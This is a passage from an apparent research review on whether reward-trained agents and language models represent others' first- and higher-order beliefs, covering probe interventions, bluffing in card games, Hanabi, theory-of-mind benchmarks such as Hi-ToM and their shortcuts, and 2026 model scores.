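An experiment on a single agent provides an example of stronger evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a reward-trained network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes. Probes suggested that the network represented where it and the boxes were going to move. The researchers then showed that these plans helped cause the agent's behaviour by writing alternative plans into the network's activity, using the directions the probes had found. Changing the agent's own route worked 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer, against about 30% with random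 probes. Changing a box's path worked 56–81% of the time, against 4–32% with random probes.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained without reward to predict the outputs of two simple automata that react to each other. Each automaton has a memory that the network cannot see. To predict well, the network needs something like a POMDP belief state for each memory.

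Linear probes recovered both belief states almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one automaton with the belief it would have had after a different sequence of events. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. The replacement worked less well for some other pairs of automata.

Separate beliefs also take fewer numbers to store than a joint belief. If two automata have three memory states each, and one automaton also has two possible outputs, a joint belief takes 17 numbers (3 × 3 × 2 − 1) and separate beliefs take seven (3 + 3 × 2 − 2). A network may therefore track agents separately because it is efficient, without treating them as having minds. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of data can be described as two automata reacting to each other, so the separation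 doesn't show that there are two agents in the world. The beliefs in their experiment aren't nested either, because the network tracks each automaton's state and not what one automaton believes about the other.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ways of fitting probes to a network that tracks hidden states. An ordinary probe recovered the network's beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activity along the directions it found barely affected the network's output. A probe with a penalty on large weights made errors more than ten times as large, yet changes based on it mostly had the expected effect. An accurate probe can therefore identify activity that the network doesn't use, and a failed intervention may show only that the researchers used the wrong probe.

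When an experiment involves several agents, experimenters also need to let the game continue after they intervene, because measuring only the first move could miss most of the effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history on which every later decision depends. For example, if an intervention makes a robot lift a different cup, the person will react, and the robot's next move will depend on that reaction.

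### Bluffing without beliefs

Programs that learn poker or the board game Stratego by playing against copies of themselves learn to bluff. Bluffing can result from training that only searches for a strategy opponents cannot exploit, so it does not prove that a program has second-order beliefs, even though the program seems to be trying to make its opponent believe something false.

In a simple card game, players A and B compete for a pot of 10 chips. A has a winning card half the time and a losing card otherwise, and only A can see which. A can bet 10 chips or show the card. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and seeing the card.

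A's best strategy is to bet with every winning card and half of the losing ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. If B calls, B gains 20 chips a third of the time and loses 10 the rest, which averages to zero, so B can't do better by calling more or less often. B's best strategy is to call half the time. A's bluffs then win 10 chips as often as they lose 10, so A can't gain by changing strategy either. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium.

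Self-play can lead to these numbers without any reasoning about beliefs. If A bluffs too rarely, B learns to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable. If A bluffs too often, B learns to call, and bluffing becomes unprofitable. Suitable training methods dampen these swings until both players are close to the equilibrium. A's final policy needs only the probabilities of betting on a winning card (1) and on a losing one (0.5), neither of which represents what B thinks.

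The difference would show if B accidentally saw A's losing card. A player that bluffs to mislead B would stop, because the bluff could no longer work. A player that had only learned the two probabilities would keep bluffing half the time, unless its training had included such accidents.

Poker and Stratego are far more complicated than this game, and a network that plays them well may track something about its opponents, but its bluffs alone don't show that it does. Agents can even influence how their opponents learn without an explicit model of them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two methods for repeated games, in which players must weigh an immediate gain against later retaliation. A LOLA agent uses a model of its opponent to work out how its own actions will change what the opponent learns. M-FOS agents learned to shape their opponents' learning without one, which surprised the researchers.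 An M-FOS agent might still internally track what its opponent is learning, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

### What others believe about beliefs

No published study appears to have shown that an agent trained only on reward represents what another agent believes about it or about a third agent. Nor does any study appear to have found a representation of another agent's false belief in such an agent and then shown that changing this representation changes the agent's actions. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave to future research whether their agents could learn to model how others perceive them.

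Ostrow (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network against opponents with a range of fixed strategies, and looked for theory-of-mind mechanisms in the network. The opponents differed in strategy, so the network could benefit from identifying their strategies but not necessarily their beliefs. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) altered the internal activity of football-playing agents to change their behavior, and tested whether the changes carried over to other roles and opponents. It did not examine what the agents represented about their opponents.

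*Escaping Local Views* (2026) trained agents for a battle game with a set of internal "concepts" and worked out what each one stood for. The concepts covered individual enemies, teammates, movement and the agent's own state. None was labelled as a belief, but the method could not have identified one, because it labels each concept by the most closely related part of the agent's observations, and those observations don't include beliefs.

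The environments also help explain the lack of evidence. In the landmark task, every agent sees where everything is, so none can be mistaken about it. In the food task, the dominant agent never acts on what it sees. In the main Overcooked experiments, the partners are networks without memory, so they cannot hold on to an outdated belief. Agents in these experiments had no reward to gain from representing a false belief, or a belief about a belief. If they did fail to represent them, that is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could produce in other environments.

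Supervised training gives some reason to think that a network that has learned to track first-order beliefs could track higher-order ones with little extra training. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small language models only on first-order Sally-Anne questions, and the models then answered second-order questions well above chance. But these models learned from correct answers about beliefs, which agents rewarded only for finding a ball or delivering soup do not receive.

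## Can second-order belief modelling be trained into game-playing agents?

Researchers have built game-playing agents that model what other players believe, and these agents often play better as a result. Designers gave the agents this ability by rewarding them separately for predicting beliefs, training them on correct answers, or writing the nested belief into the program by hand; the ordinary reward for playing well did not produce it.

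### A reward for predicting beliefs

Aru and colleagues had warned that an agent can solve a social task by a shortcut, so its success is weak evidence of theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) instead trained agents to represent beliefs explicitly, then used those beliefs to help with the task.

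Oguntola and colleagues began by making each agent's own beliefs readable. They added a layer in which each output stands for a named belief, such as whether a door is locked, and trained it against the true state of the world. In an ordinary policy network, nobody can say in advance what a given internal number stands for. Researchers call the added layer a concept bottleneck because information has to pass through the named concepts to reach the action.

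A short list of beliefs may leave out things that the agent needs, so a second set of numbers, the residual, carries the rest. If the residual also contained the beliefs, the policy could ignore the readable layer. Training therefore penalises mutual information, a measure of how much the residual reveals about the beliefs. The full loss has three weighted parts:

L = α L(task) + β L(belief) + γ L(residual)

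The first part comes from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second measures errors about the world, and the third measures the overlap between the beliefs and the residual.

Each agent also predicts every other agent's beliefs. It starts from its own beliefs and adds a learned correction for each agent, so a correction of zero means assuming that the other agent sees things the same way. Suppose a door is locked but agent A thinks it is unlocked. Agent B should believe that the door is locked and that A thinks it is unlocked. (The paper uses this example but prints B's two beliefs the wrong way round.) The agent's reward then becomes

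r = r(task) − λ × average error in predicting agents' beliefs

where λ sets how much the predictions count. Such a bonus is an intrinsic reward, because it does not come from the game itself. Oguntola and colleagues chose a reward over ordinary supervised training because they wanted agents to seek out situations in which others' beliefs are predictable, for example by watching them.

As a side effect, the bonus favours situations in which other agents are certain, whether or not they are right. This is because the error for beliefs with a few possible answers is measured by cross-entropy, which is above zero even for a perfect prediction if the other agent is unsure. The error is at least 0.69 for a 50–50 belief but can be 0 for a certain one.

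Oguntola and colleagues tested the method in a game of deception with two landmarks, two "good" agents and one adversary. One landmark is the target, but neither side is told which. The good agents earn more when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. They can observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary has to work out the target from how they move, so going straight to it would give it away. The agents' beliefs covered which landmark was the target and the weight on each agent's distance.

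| Training | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order beliefs for all | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Same, plus the bonus for good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Same, plus the bonus for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

The bonus raised the good agents' reward by 0.55 and the adversary's by 1.16 compared with first-order beliefs alone. Good agents with the bonus sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, and an adversary with the bonus headed for a landmark more decisively.

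The adversary's gain is more convincing than the good agents' gain. The reported variance of the good agents' reward is 0.44, a standard deviation of about 0.66, which is larger than their gain. Each figure averages only five training runs, and Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also did not compare the bonus with ordinary supervised training on others' beliefs, so the experiment can't show that the bonus works better.

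The system learned first-order beliefs from true labels. Its second-order predictions affected training through a reward, but calculating that reward required access to the other agents' actual belief layers. The agents don't need this access after training, so they can play with people or other kinds of agent. It is also unclear how the second-order predictions improve, because the loss has no term for them and PPO makes rewarded actions more likely, but predictions are not actions. The reward may have worked mainly by changing where the agents went.

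### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds a pile in each of five colours, playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use a turn and one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand.

Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and the spare red 1s and 2s are in the discard pile. Two red 3s, two red 4s and one red 5 remain. Ben knows from an earlier hint that one of his cards is red. Ann can see that it is a 3, which he could safely play. If Ben sees no red cards in Ann's hand, he thinks there is a 2 in 5 chance that his card is a 3, and he will probably not risk playing it. Ann could truthfully tell him "red" or "three", but he already knows the card is red, so only "three" would make him certain that he can play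 it. To choose well, Ann has to consider what Ben already believes.

His belief also depends on Ann's hand, which he can see and she cannot. If she holds the other red 3, Ben can rule out that copy, and his estimate falls to 1 in 4. If she holds a red 4 instead, it rises to 1 in 2. Ann therefore has to guess her own hand before she can work out what Ben believes about his.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021), a hand-written formula calculates the probability of each hand a player could hold. It counts the cards the player has not seen and removes those that conflict with the hints. The agent then assumes that it holds its own most likely hand and repeats the count from its partner's side. Fuchs and colleagues call this estimate of the partner's belief "level 1", which is a second-order belief. Averaging over many possible hands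 would be more accurate than assuming the most likely one, but the running time grew with the number of samples, and small samples led to low scores.

They gave these probabilities to Rainbow, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a bonus for moves that bring the partner's estimated belief closer to the partner's actual cards. In the example, the hint "three" would earn a bonus and "red" would not. Calculating the bonus doesn't break the rules of the game, because the agent sees its partner's cards and estimates the partner's belief. The table shows average scores when copies of the same agent play together.

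| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| With beliefs about its own hand | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| With beliefs about partners' beliefs too | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

The nested version beat Rainbow with every number of players, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. But the four-player game was the only one in which it clearly beat the version with beliefs about its own hand. Fuchs and colleagues also found that nested beliefs without the bonus brought no improvement over Rainbow. The nested beliefs seem to have helped mainly in calculating a useful reward, and less as information for choosing a move.

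A bonus weight of 2 gave the best scores, and performance fell sharply above 10. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that agents with too large a bonus used all their hints to reveal each other's cards and neglected the piles.

These agents learned from reward when to give a hint, but the formula supplied the assumption that partners have beliefs. The formula also uses only a hint's literal content. If Ann tells Ben that his card is red, the formula rules out only the cards that are not red, whereas a human Ben might also infer that he can play the card, because Ann chose to mention it. Because hints must be true, they can leave Ben uncertain about his card but can never lead the formula to rule out the right answer. The agents therefore had to model only a partner's ignorance, which is easier than modelling a false belief.

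### Does first-order training carry over to higher orders?

Designers would need to supply much less if a network that learns about first-order beliefs could handle second-order ones without further training. Wang and Wang ran the most direct test of this, training small language models only on correct answers to first-order Sally-Anne questions.

In each story, four to six characters enter a room, and each moves an object to one of three or four containers before leaving for good. Wang and Wang controlled how many characters saw others leave, and represented this as links between characters. For each of 12 combinations of characters, links and containers, they trained a network of about 370 million parameters from scratch on at least a million examples.

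The networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on first-order questions. Accuracy fell most between first and second order, and usually much less between second and third. Wang and Wang argue that this matches human development, in which reasoning about beliefs about beliefs is the big step. Every average was above the 33% expected from guessing among three containers.

However, guessing is too easy a standard to beat. Take the question "Where does A think B thinks the object is?" If A was in the room when B left, the correct answer is where the object was when B left. Otherwise, under Wang and Wang's rules, A attributes A's own belief to B. A network that ignored B and answered the question it had learned to answer in training, "Where does A think the object is?", would therefore often be right.

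With four characters there are 12 ordered pairs, and four links cover four of them. The shortcut gives the right answer for the other eight pairs. For the four linked pairs it is right a third of the time, when A and B happen to have chosen the same container. Its expected score is therefore 8/12 + 4/12 × 1/3, or about 78%. The last column of the table gives the expected score for each combination with three containers.

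| Characters | Links | Second-order accuracy | Third-order accuracy | Second-order score if B is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 64% | 77% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 50% | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 64% | 84% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 57% | 82% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 46% | 80% |

The networks scored higher than the shortcut only in the simplest setting, and by about one point. They would have scored higher if they had followed the shortcut consistently, so they cannot have done so, but their scores are no evidence that they worked out what A thinks B thinks. A network with 1.1 billion parameters provides better evidence, because it scored above 80% on both higher orders, which is more than the shortcut scores in most settings. The clearest test would use only questions in which A saw B leave and the two had chosen different containers.

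### When do higher orders pay?

Higher orders of belief modelling may not be worth the computation, even if designers can build them in. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much each order helps by simulating agents in four competitive games: rock–paper–scissors, two versions of it with five options, and a bidding game. The researchers wrote the nested beliefs in by hand. During play, the agents adjusted only the probabilities in those beliefs and their confidence in each order of reasoning.

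Suppose two players of rock–paper–scissors have both mostly played paper. An agent without theory of mind expects its opponent to play paper again, so it plays scissors. An agent with first-order theory of mind reasons that its opponent expects paper and will play scissors, so it plays rock. An agent with second-order theory of mind reasons that its opponent expects it to play scissors and will therefore play rock, so it plays paper.

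An agent doesn't know how deeply its opponent reasons, so it makes a prediction at each order of reasoning available to it and checks which predictions are correct. With a learning speed of 0.6, a correct first-order prediction raises the agent's confidence in that order from 0.9 to 0.96, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.36. Confidence in a higher order grows only when the lower orders that use theory of mind have failed to predict the move. This makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent.

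Agents with first-order theory of mind clearly beat those with none, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. A third order helped only slightly, and a fourth hardly at all. In the bidding game, where scores could range from −1 to 1, third-order agents averaged more than 0.1 against second-order agents only when the opponent did not learn at all. The pattern remained when agents had five options instead of three.

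De Weerd and colleagues attribute the weak advantage of third-order theory of mind to its effect on the opponent. Both agents move up to reasoning at second order. The second-order agent can then no longer predict its opponent, so it loses confidence in theory of mind and goes back to expecting past moves to repeat. When the third-order agent drops to a lower order to exploit this, the second-order agent recognises the change and regains its confidence. These repeated changes of strategy make the second-order agent hard to model. Theory of mind did not always help at the lower orders either. In simple games like rock–paper–scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from representing its beliefs.

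A later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), suggests that the value of each order of theory of mind depends on how much the situation changes. In its game, three players need coloured chips to cross a board. Two of them make rival offers to the third, who accepts the better offer or refuses both. These agents' theory of mind was hand-written too.

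When the board and goals stayed the same for 1,000 practice games, a negotiator without theory of mind gained an average of 14.8 points from trading with a rival of the same kind. One with first-order theory of mind gained 16.8. The gap was much wider when the goals changed from game to game. When the board and chips changed as well, negotiators without theory of mind gained nothing, because they relied on learning which offers get accepted, which is little use when a situation never recurs.

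Third-order theory of mind also helped in this game, provided the rival used theory of mind, while a fourth order still added nothing. But when both negotiators used second-order theory of mind, each gained 14.4 points, slightly less than when neither used any. The player choosing between their offers gained 28.1 points instead of 21.4, because the rivals competed by making more generous offers.

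In this negotiation game, everyone sees the board, the chips and the offers, so the two rivals form identical beliefs about which offers will succeed. A higher-order agent reasons through more steps of strategy, but it never has to notice that someone is mistaken about the world. The results therefore don't show how many orders of reasoning a robot needs to deal with a person who didn't see the ball being moved.

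### Adapting to a partner's intentions

Cooperating agents may gain more from recognising what kind of partner they have than from reasoning more deeply. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must work with unfamiliar partners without extra training. The usual method trains one agent with many different partners, but Ni and colleagues argue that this agent often settles on a single strategy that works tolerably with everyone.

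A signalling game illustrates this. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob has to guess the number from her action. Each pair trained together invents its own code, so a Bob who meets a new Alice has to learn her code as they play. With few codes in training, one general-purpose Bob did about as well as a system that chose among specialists, but it fell behind as the number of codes grew.

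Ni and colleagues trained ten partners for the cooking game Overcooked and grouped them by how well they played with one another. They then used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each group. Using labels from the game, they also trained separate networks to predict a partner's next subgoal, such as fetching an onion. One network was trained on all the groups, and one was trained on each group. With a new partner, the system picks the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network.

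The system matched or beat a single general-purpose agent in six of seven kitchen layouts when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. It models the partner's intentions but not its beliefs. Even modelling intentions may not have been essential, since the system did only slightly worse when its networks predicted just the partner's next basic action, such as moving left. A single network can also adapt to its partner, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' Overcooked agent did when its partner's strengths changed.

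### Adapting to a partner's order

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B estimate how deeply a partner reasons. The researchers wrote the orders of theory of mind into the steps the model follows, and did not train it.

In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and each earns 5 points if the choices differ. The game starts just after both have made the same choice. An order-0 agent treats its partner's last choice as fixed, so it switches. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. Two order-0 agents therefore keep switching together, and two order-1 agents keep staying together. Over 15 rounds, both pairs scored 0, while an order-0 agent paired with an order-1 agent scored the maximum of 75.

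Mu and colleagues conclude that partners coordinate best when their orders differ by one. In this game, though, an order-2 agent expects its partner to stay and so switches, exactly as an order-0 agent does. Partners coordinate when one switches and the other stays, and the order-2 agent's deeper reasoning adds nothing to this. The pattern did extend to Overcooked, where pairs one order apart finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, while other pairs averaged at least 84, with a limit of 100.

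The adaptive agent keeps three models of its partner, one each for orders 0, 1 and 2, and compares their predictions with what the partner does. One version always uses the model with the fewest mistakes. Another, called Hedge, reduces a model's weight after each mistake and picks a model at random according to the weights. In the simple game, both versions averaged at least 70 points with partners of a fixed order. But two copies of the first version scored 0 together, probably because they kept switching in the same way at the same time. Two Hedge agents averaged 68, since their random choices could break the deadlock.

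Matching the agents' orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the language model's choices more random. An order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent then averaged 46.5 points, fewer than the 64 to 66 that order-0 and order-2 agents scored together.

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with a partner trained by reinforcement learning in Overcooked. The version that relies on the best model gave order 0 a weight of 80% and order 2 a weight of 16%. The other version, Hedge, split the weight more evenly, at 55% and 36%. Mu and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained partner shows no genuine theory of mind. The evidence is limited, because orders 0 and 2 sometimes lead to the same action, and a network could keep track of its partner without behaving like any of the three models. Across a range of partners, the reward-trained agent coordinated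 about as well as the two adaptive versions, finishing in 49.1 steps on average, compared with their 48.1 and 49.2.

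## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to reason about nested beliefs?

Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a language model's score on questions about nested beliefs, but on one of the most widely used tests, much of the rise probably comes from shortcuts. On data that researchers had checked for shortcuts, training on first-order questions also improved answers to second-order ones. In both cases, the models were rewarded for correct answers about beliefs, so these studies don't show what an agent would learn from an ordinary task.

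### Reward for correct answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and is trained with rewards later. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a story and a question, and had them write 16 responses, each with reasoning and a final answer. A program added 1 point for the right format and 2 for the right answer, and subtracted the same amount if either was wrong.

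Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four have the right answer. Those four earn 3 points each and the others earn −1 each, so the average is 0. Training then makes the four above-average responses more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 earned the same score, the model would learn nothing from the question. *ZenGen* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model gets right some of the time.

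The gridworld agents started with no knowledge of other agents, whereas a language model has been trained on many stories about people who are mistaken or deceived. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions with 15 possible answers. Before any reward training on beliefs, it correctly answered 65.8% of first-order questions and 48.3% of second-order questions, compared with about 7% for guessing. Reward may therefore strengthen an ability the model already has. The reward is also more informative than in the gridworlds, because the answer key states what each character believes.

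### Two studies of the same benchmark

Both studies used Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories in which five characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one at a time. The questions range from zero order (where the object really is) to fourth order, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

Lu and colleagues trained five models on 3,200 questions, which included Hi-ToM questions only up to third order, and tested them on 600 fourth-order questions. The score of the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, rose from 23.83% to 85.83%, and that of the highest-scoring model rose from 17.83% to 94.50%. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 46.17%.

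The smaller models wrote less as they improved. The responses of a model with 1.5 billion parameters became 88% shorter while its overall benchmark score rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

The researchers' best model, which had 7 billion parameters, continued to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.33% when it was given this reasoning with the conclusions removed, so the reasoning contained useful information, although a sentence before the conclusion may sometimes have revealed the answer. But models trained directly on the correct answers, without reward or written reasoning, did about as well. The smallest of these scored 88.17% on the fourth-order questions.

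Sarangi and Salam trained their model on 900 questions from the first three orders, and its fourth-order score rose similarly, from 34.2% to 94.2%. They doubted that it had learned theory of mind, because its scores increased with the order of the question, from 73.3% at first order to 77.5% at second, 86.7% at third and 94.2% at fourth. The improvement also did not extend to OpenToM, a benchmark with more natural stories, where the model scored 43% on second-order questions about location before training and 42% after.

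Training on another benchmark, FANToM, had a similarly narrow effect. After training, a model answered FANToM's two-choice questions about false beliefs with 91.5% accuracy. When asked to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

### Why scores should not rise with difficulty

A model that works out a nested belief one layer at a time has more chances to make a mistake on a fourth-order question than on a first-order one. If it gets each layer right 90% of the time, it will answer 90% of first-order questions correctly but only about 66% of fourth-order ones. If scores rise with the order instead, that suggests the model uses a different method, which works better when the question names more people.

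A simplified Hi-ToM story with a single scene shows how this could happen. Everyone sees what happens until they leave. As in Wang and Wang's stories, Ann assumes that Ben shares her belief unless she saw him leave. Whichever of them leaves first, the right answer to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is?" is where the object was when that person left. The same holds for longer chains of names.

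Suppose a model always answers with the place where the object was when the first character left. With five characters, a first-order question names that character one time in five, and a fourth-order question, which names four characters, includes them four times in five. The model would score at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the four orders without tracking anyone's beliefs. The table compares this rule with Sarangi and Salam's results for models they trained on different orders.

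| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Second order only | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Third order only | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
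| "First to leave" rule, one scene | at least 20% | at least 40% | at least 60% | at least 80% |

The model trained only on fourth-order questions closely follows the rule's pattern. This doesn't prove that it used the rule, since many Hi-ToM stories have several scenes and some include false claims. But the training nearly halved its score on first-order questions, which would be strange if it had learned to work out what the characters believe.

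Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a different rule, which is to answer with the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves. They report that it gets 95% of all Hi-ToM questions right, and 99% at third and fourth order. (They do not specify which departure counts if someone leaves more than once. In a sample story that Lu and colleagues print, the rule works for Oliver's first two departures but not his last.)

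*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how many different events a question depends on. If Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake being moved for the last time, and all know that the others are watching, that one event settles where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. The question has four layers, but it can be answered without keeping track of four separate views.

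The Hi-ToM benchmark offers more shortcuts at higher orders. Of its 120 second-order questions, 48 depended on two different events, but only three of its 120 fourth-order questions depended on four. The right answer also matched the object's real location or the answer to a lower-order question in 66.7% of second-order questions and 85.0% of fourth-order ones.

Hi-ToM's answer key is also inconsistent. Each question appears twice, with different instructions, and the two copies have different official answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

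### Does first-order training carry over to second order?

Sarangi and Salam's first-order run suggests that the training carries over only slightly to higher-order questions. Second-order accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.7%, or ten more correct answers if they used all 120 questions. Third-order accuracy also rose, but fourth-order accuracy fell.

Zhong and colleagues found a much larger effect on other data. They first checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest simple rules and testing whether any beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for giveaways in the wording. Four benchmarks failed, including Hi-ToM, and the researchers used the other four.

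They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on first-order questions from OpenToM, rewarding correct answers that came with written reasoning. Its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.67% to 74.33%. On ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations, the same procedure raised second-order accuracy from 62.22% to 84.78%.

Most of this improvement did not depend on reward. A model trained on the correct answers to first-order OpenToM questions, without reward or written reasoning, scored 65.33% on second-order questions. Reward and reasoning together therefore account for about 9 of the 29 points. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on both first- and second-order questions, training with reward alone worked less well than training with reward and written reasoning, so the reasoning seems to matter.

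Some of the second-order improvement may still come from ignoring one of the people named, a shortcut that Wang and Wang's test allows. The researchers' error analysis makes this plausible, because about half of the genuine mistakes remaining after reward training came from tracking the wrong person or object, for instance by reducing a second-order question to a first-order one.

The researchers also tested whether the models relied on superficial cues by making small changes that reversed a story's correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The reward-trained model's OpenToM score fell from 89.14% to 81.24%, while the score of the model trained directly on answers fell from 83.14% to 66.00%. This suggests that reward training with reasoning made the model rely more on the relevant parts of the story.

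These results are stronger evidence of transfer than Wang and Wang's results from small networks trained from scratch, though they partly reflect text from the model's earlier training. To improve the reasoning directly, *ZenGen* has a judge score it, for example on whether the model identifies where a belief came from.

### How well do the models of 2026 do?

The models in these training experiments were small, but nested beliefs are still difficult for much larger models when the questions block shortcuts. In the HopToM benchmark (You et al.), every layer of a question depends on a different event. Its stories include secret observers and characters who others wrongly believe saw something. The table shows the results from October 2026 for four models that reasoned step by step.

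| Model | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 58% | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 59% | 56% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 63% | 56% | 43% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 68% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

Turning on the models' extended "thinking" mode raised the averages to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Their second-order scores would presumably be higher still in this mode, and newer models may do better. People also did poorly in a small pilot, answering 33.3% of the questions correctly overall and about 9% at fourth and fifth order, though they could not reread the stories.

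On Hi-ToM, GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues' smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, scored 81.00% after training directly on answers. A model that small is very unlikely to understand beliefs as well as GPT-6 Sol, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

The study by You and colleagues also covered the mistakes of two models whose internal activity they could examine, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the belief of the last person named. Arslan and colleagues found that five-year-olds most often made the same mistake, answering "toy box" in the chocolate story.

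The researchers then blocked the models' access to individual paragraphs. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled the full question made that answer far less likely. When a model had instead given the answer to a question with fewer layers of belief, blocking the paragraph that settled the simpler question usually had the largest effect. These results show which evidence the models used, but not how they represented anyone's beliefs.

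Models do much better when a program does part of the work. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, have a model reconstruct the story as the first person named would see it, then reconstruct the next person's view from that version, and so on. They report that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 reach 100% on Hi-ToM with this method. You et al. got only 61–80% when they ran it on their four models. The conflicting answer keys may explain some of the difference, since no model can consistently match both.

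You et al. propose a method in which the model records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and a program then looks up the answer in those records. With thinking turned on, this raised average accuracy on HopToM to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. When the researchers replaced the models' records with correct ones for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all 90 correctly, so the remaining errors in that sample came from the models' records.

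### Knowing when beliefs matter

None of these tests requires the model to decide whether other people's beliefs matter and how many layers of belief to consider. Wagner and colleagues treat this decision as separate from the reasoning itself.

Without seeing the stories, GPT-4o correctly identified the order of theory of mind required by 92% of 100 Hi-ToM questions, and by all of them when it could reason first. Adding the stories made no difference. On FANToM, it was right 86% of the time without reasoning first and 92% with it. The model could tell from the wording alone what kind of reasoning a question needed, so any difficulty lay in carrying out that reasoning.

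A robot gets no hints about how deeply to reason, and it may suspect a trick when a person is only tidying up. Wagner and colleagues point out that deeper reasoning takes more effort and can lead an agent to see harmful intentions in a cooperative partner. They recommend tests in which the model takes part in an interaction and has to decide how deeply to reason.

Even when a question is explicitly about beliefs, much of the difficulty may lie in keeping track of events. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate each story into a list of actions and a program to work out the state of the world after each action. On MuMa-ToM, a benchmark about several people acting and talking, this raised GPT-4o's score from 41.8% to 88.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 58.6% to 88.6%, compared with 93.5% for people.

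Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mainly by misreading the story or losing track of it. But their program also records what each character has seen and heard, which is a large part of working out what someone believes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to following the story better.

### Learning from a partner's thoughts

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to predict its partner's hidden reasoning and tested it in games where nobody asks about beliefs. The training did not reward the model for playing well.

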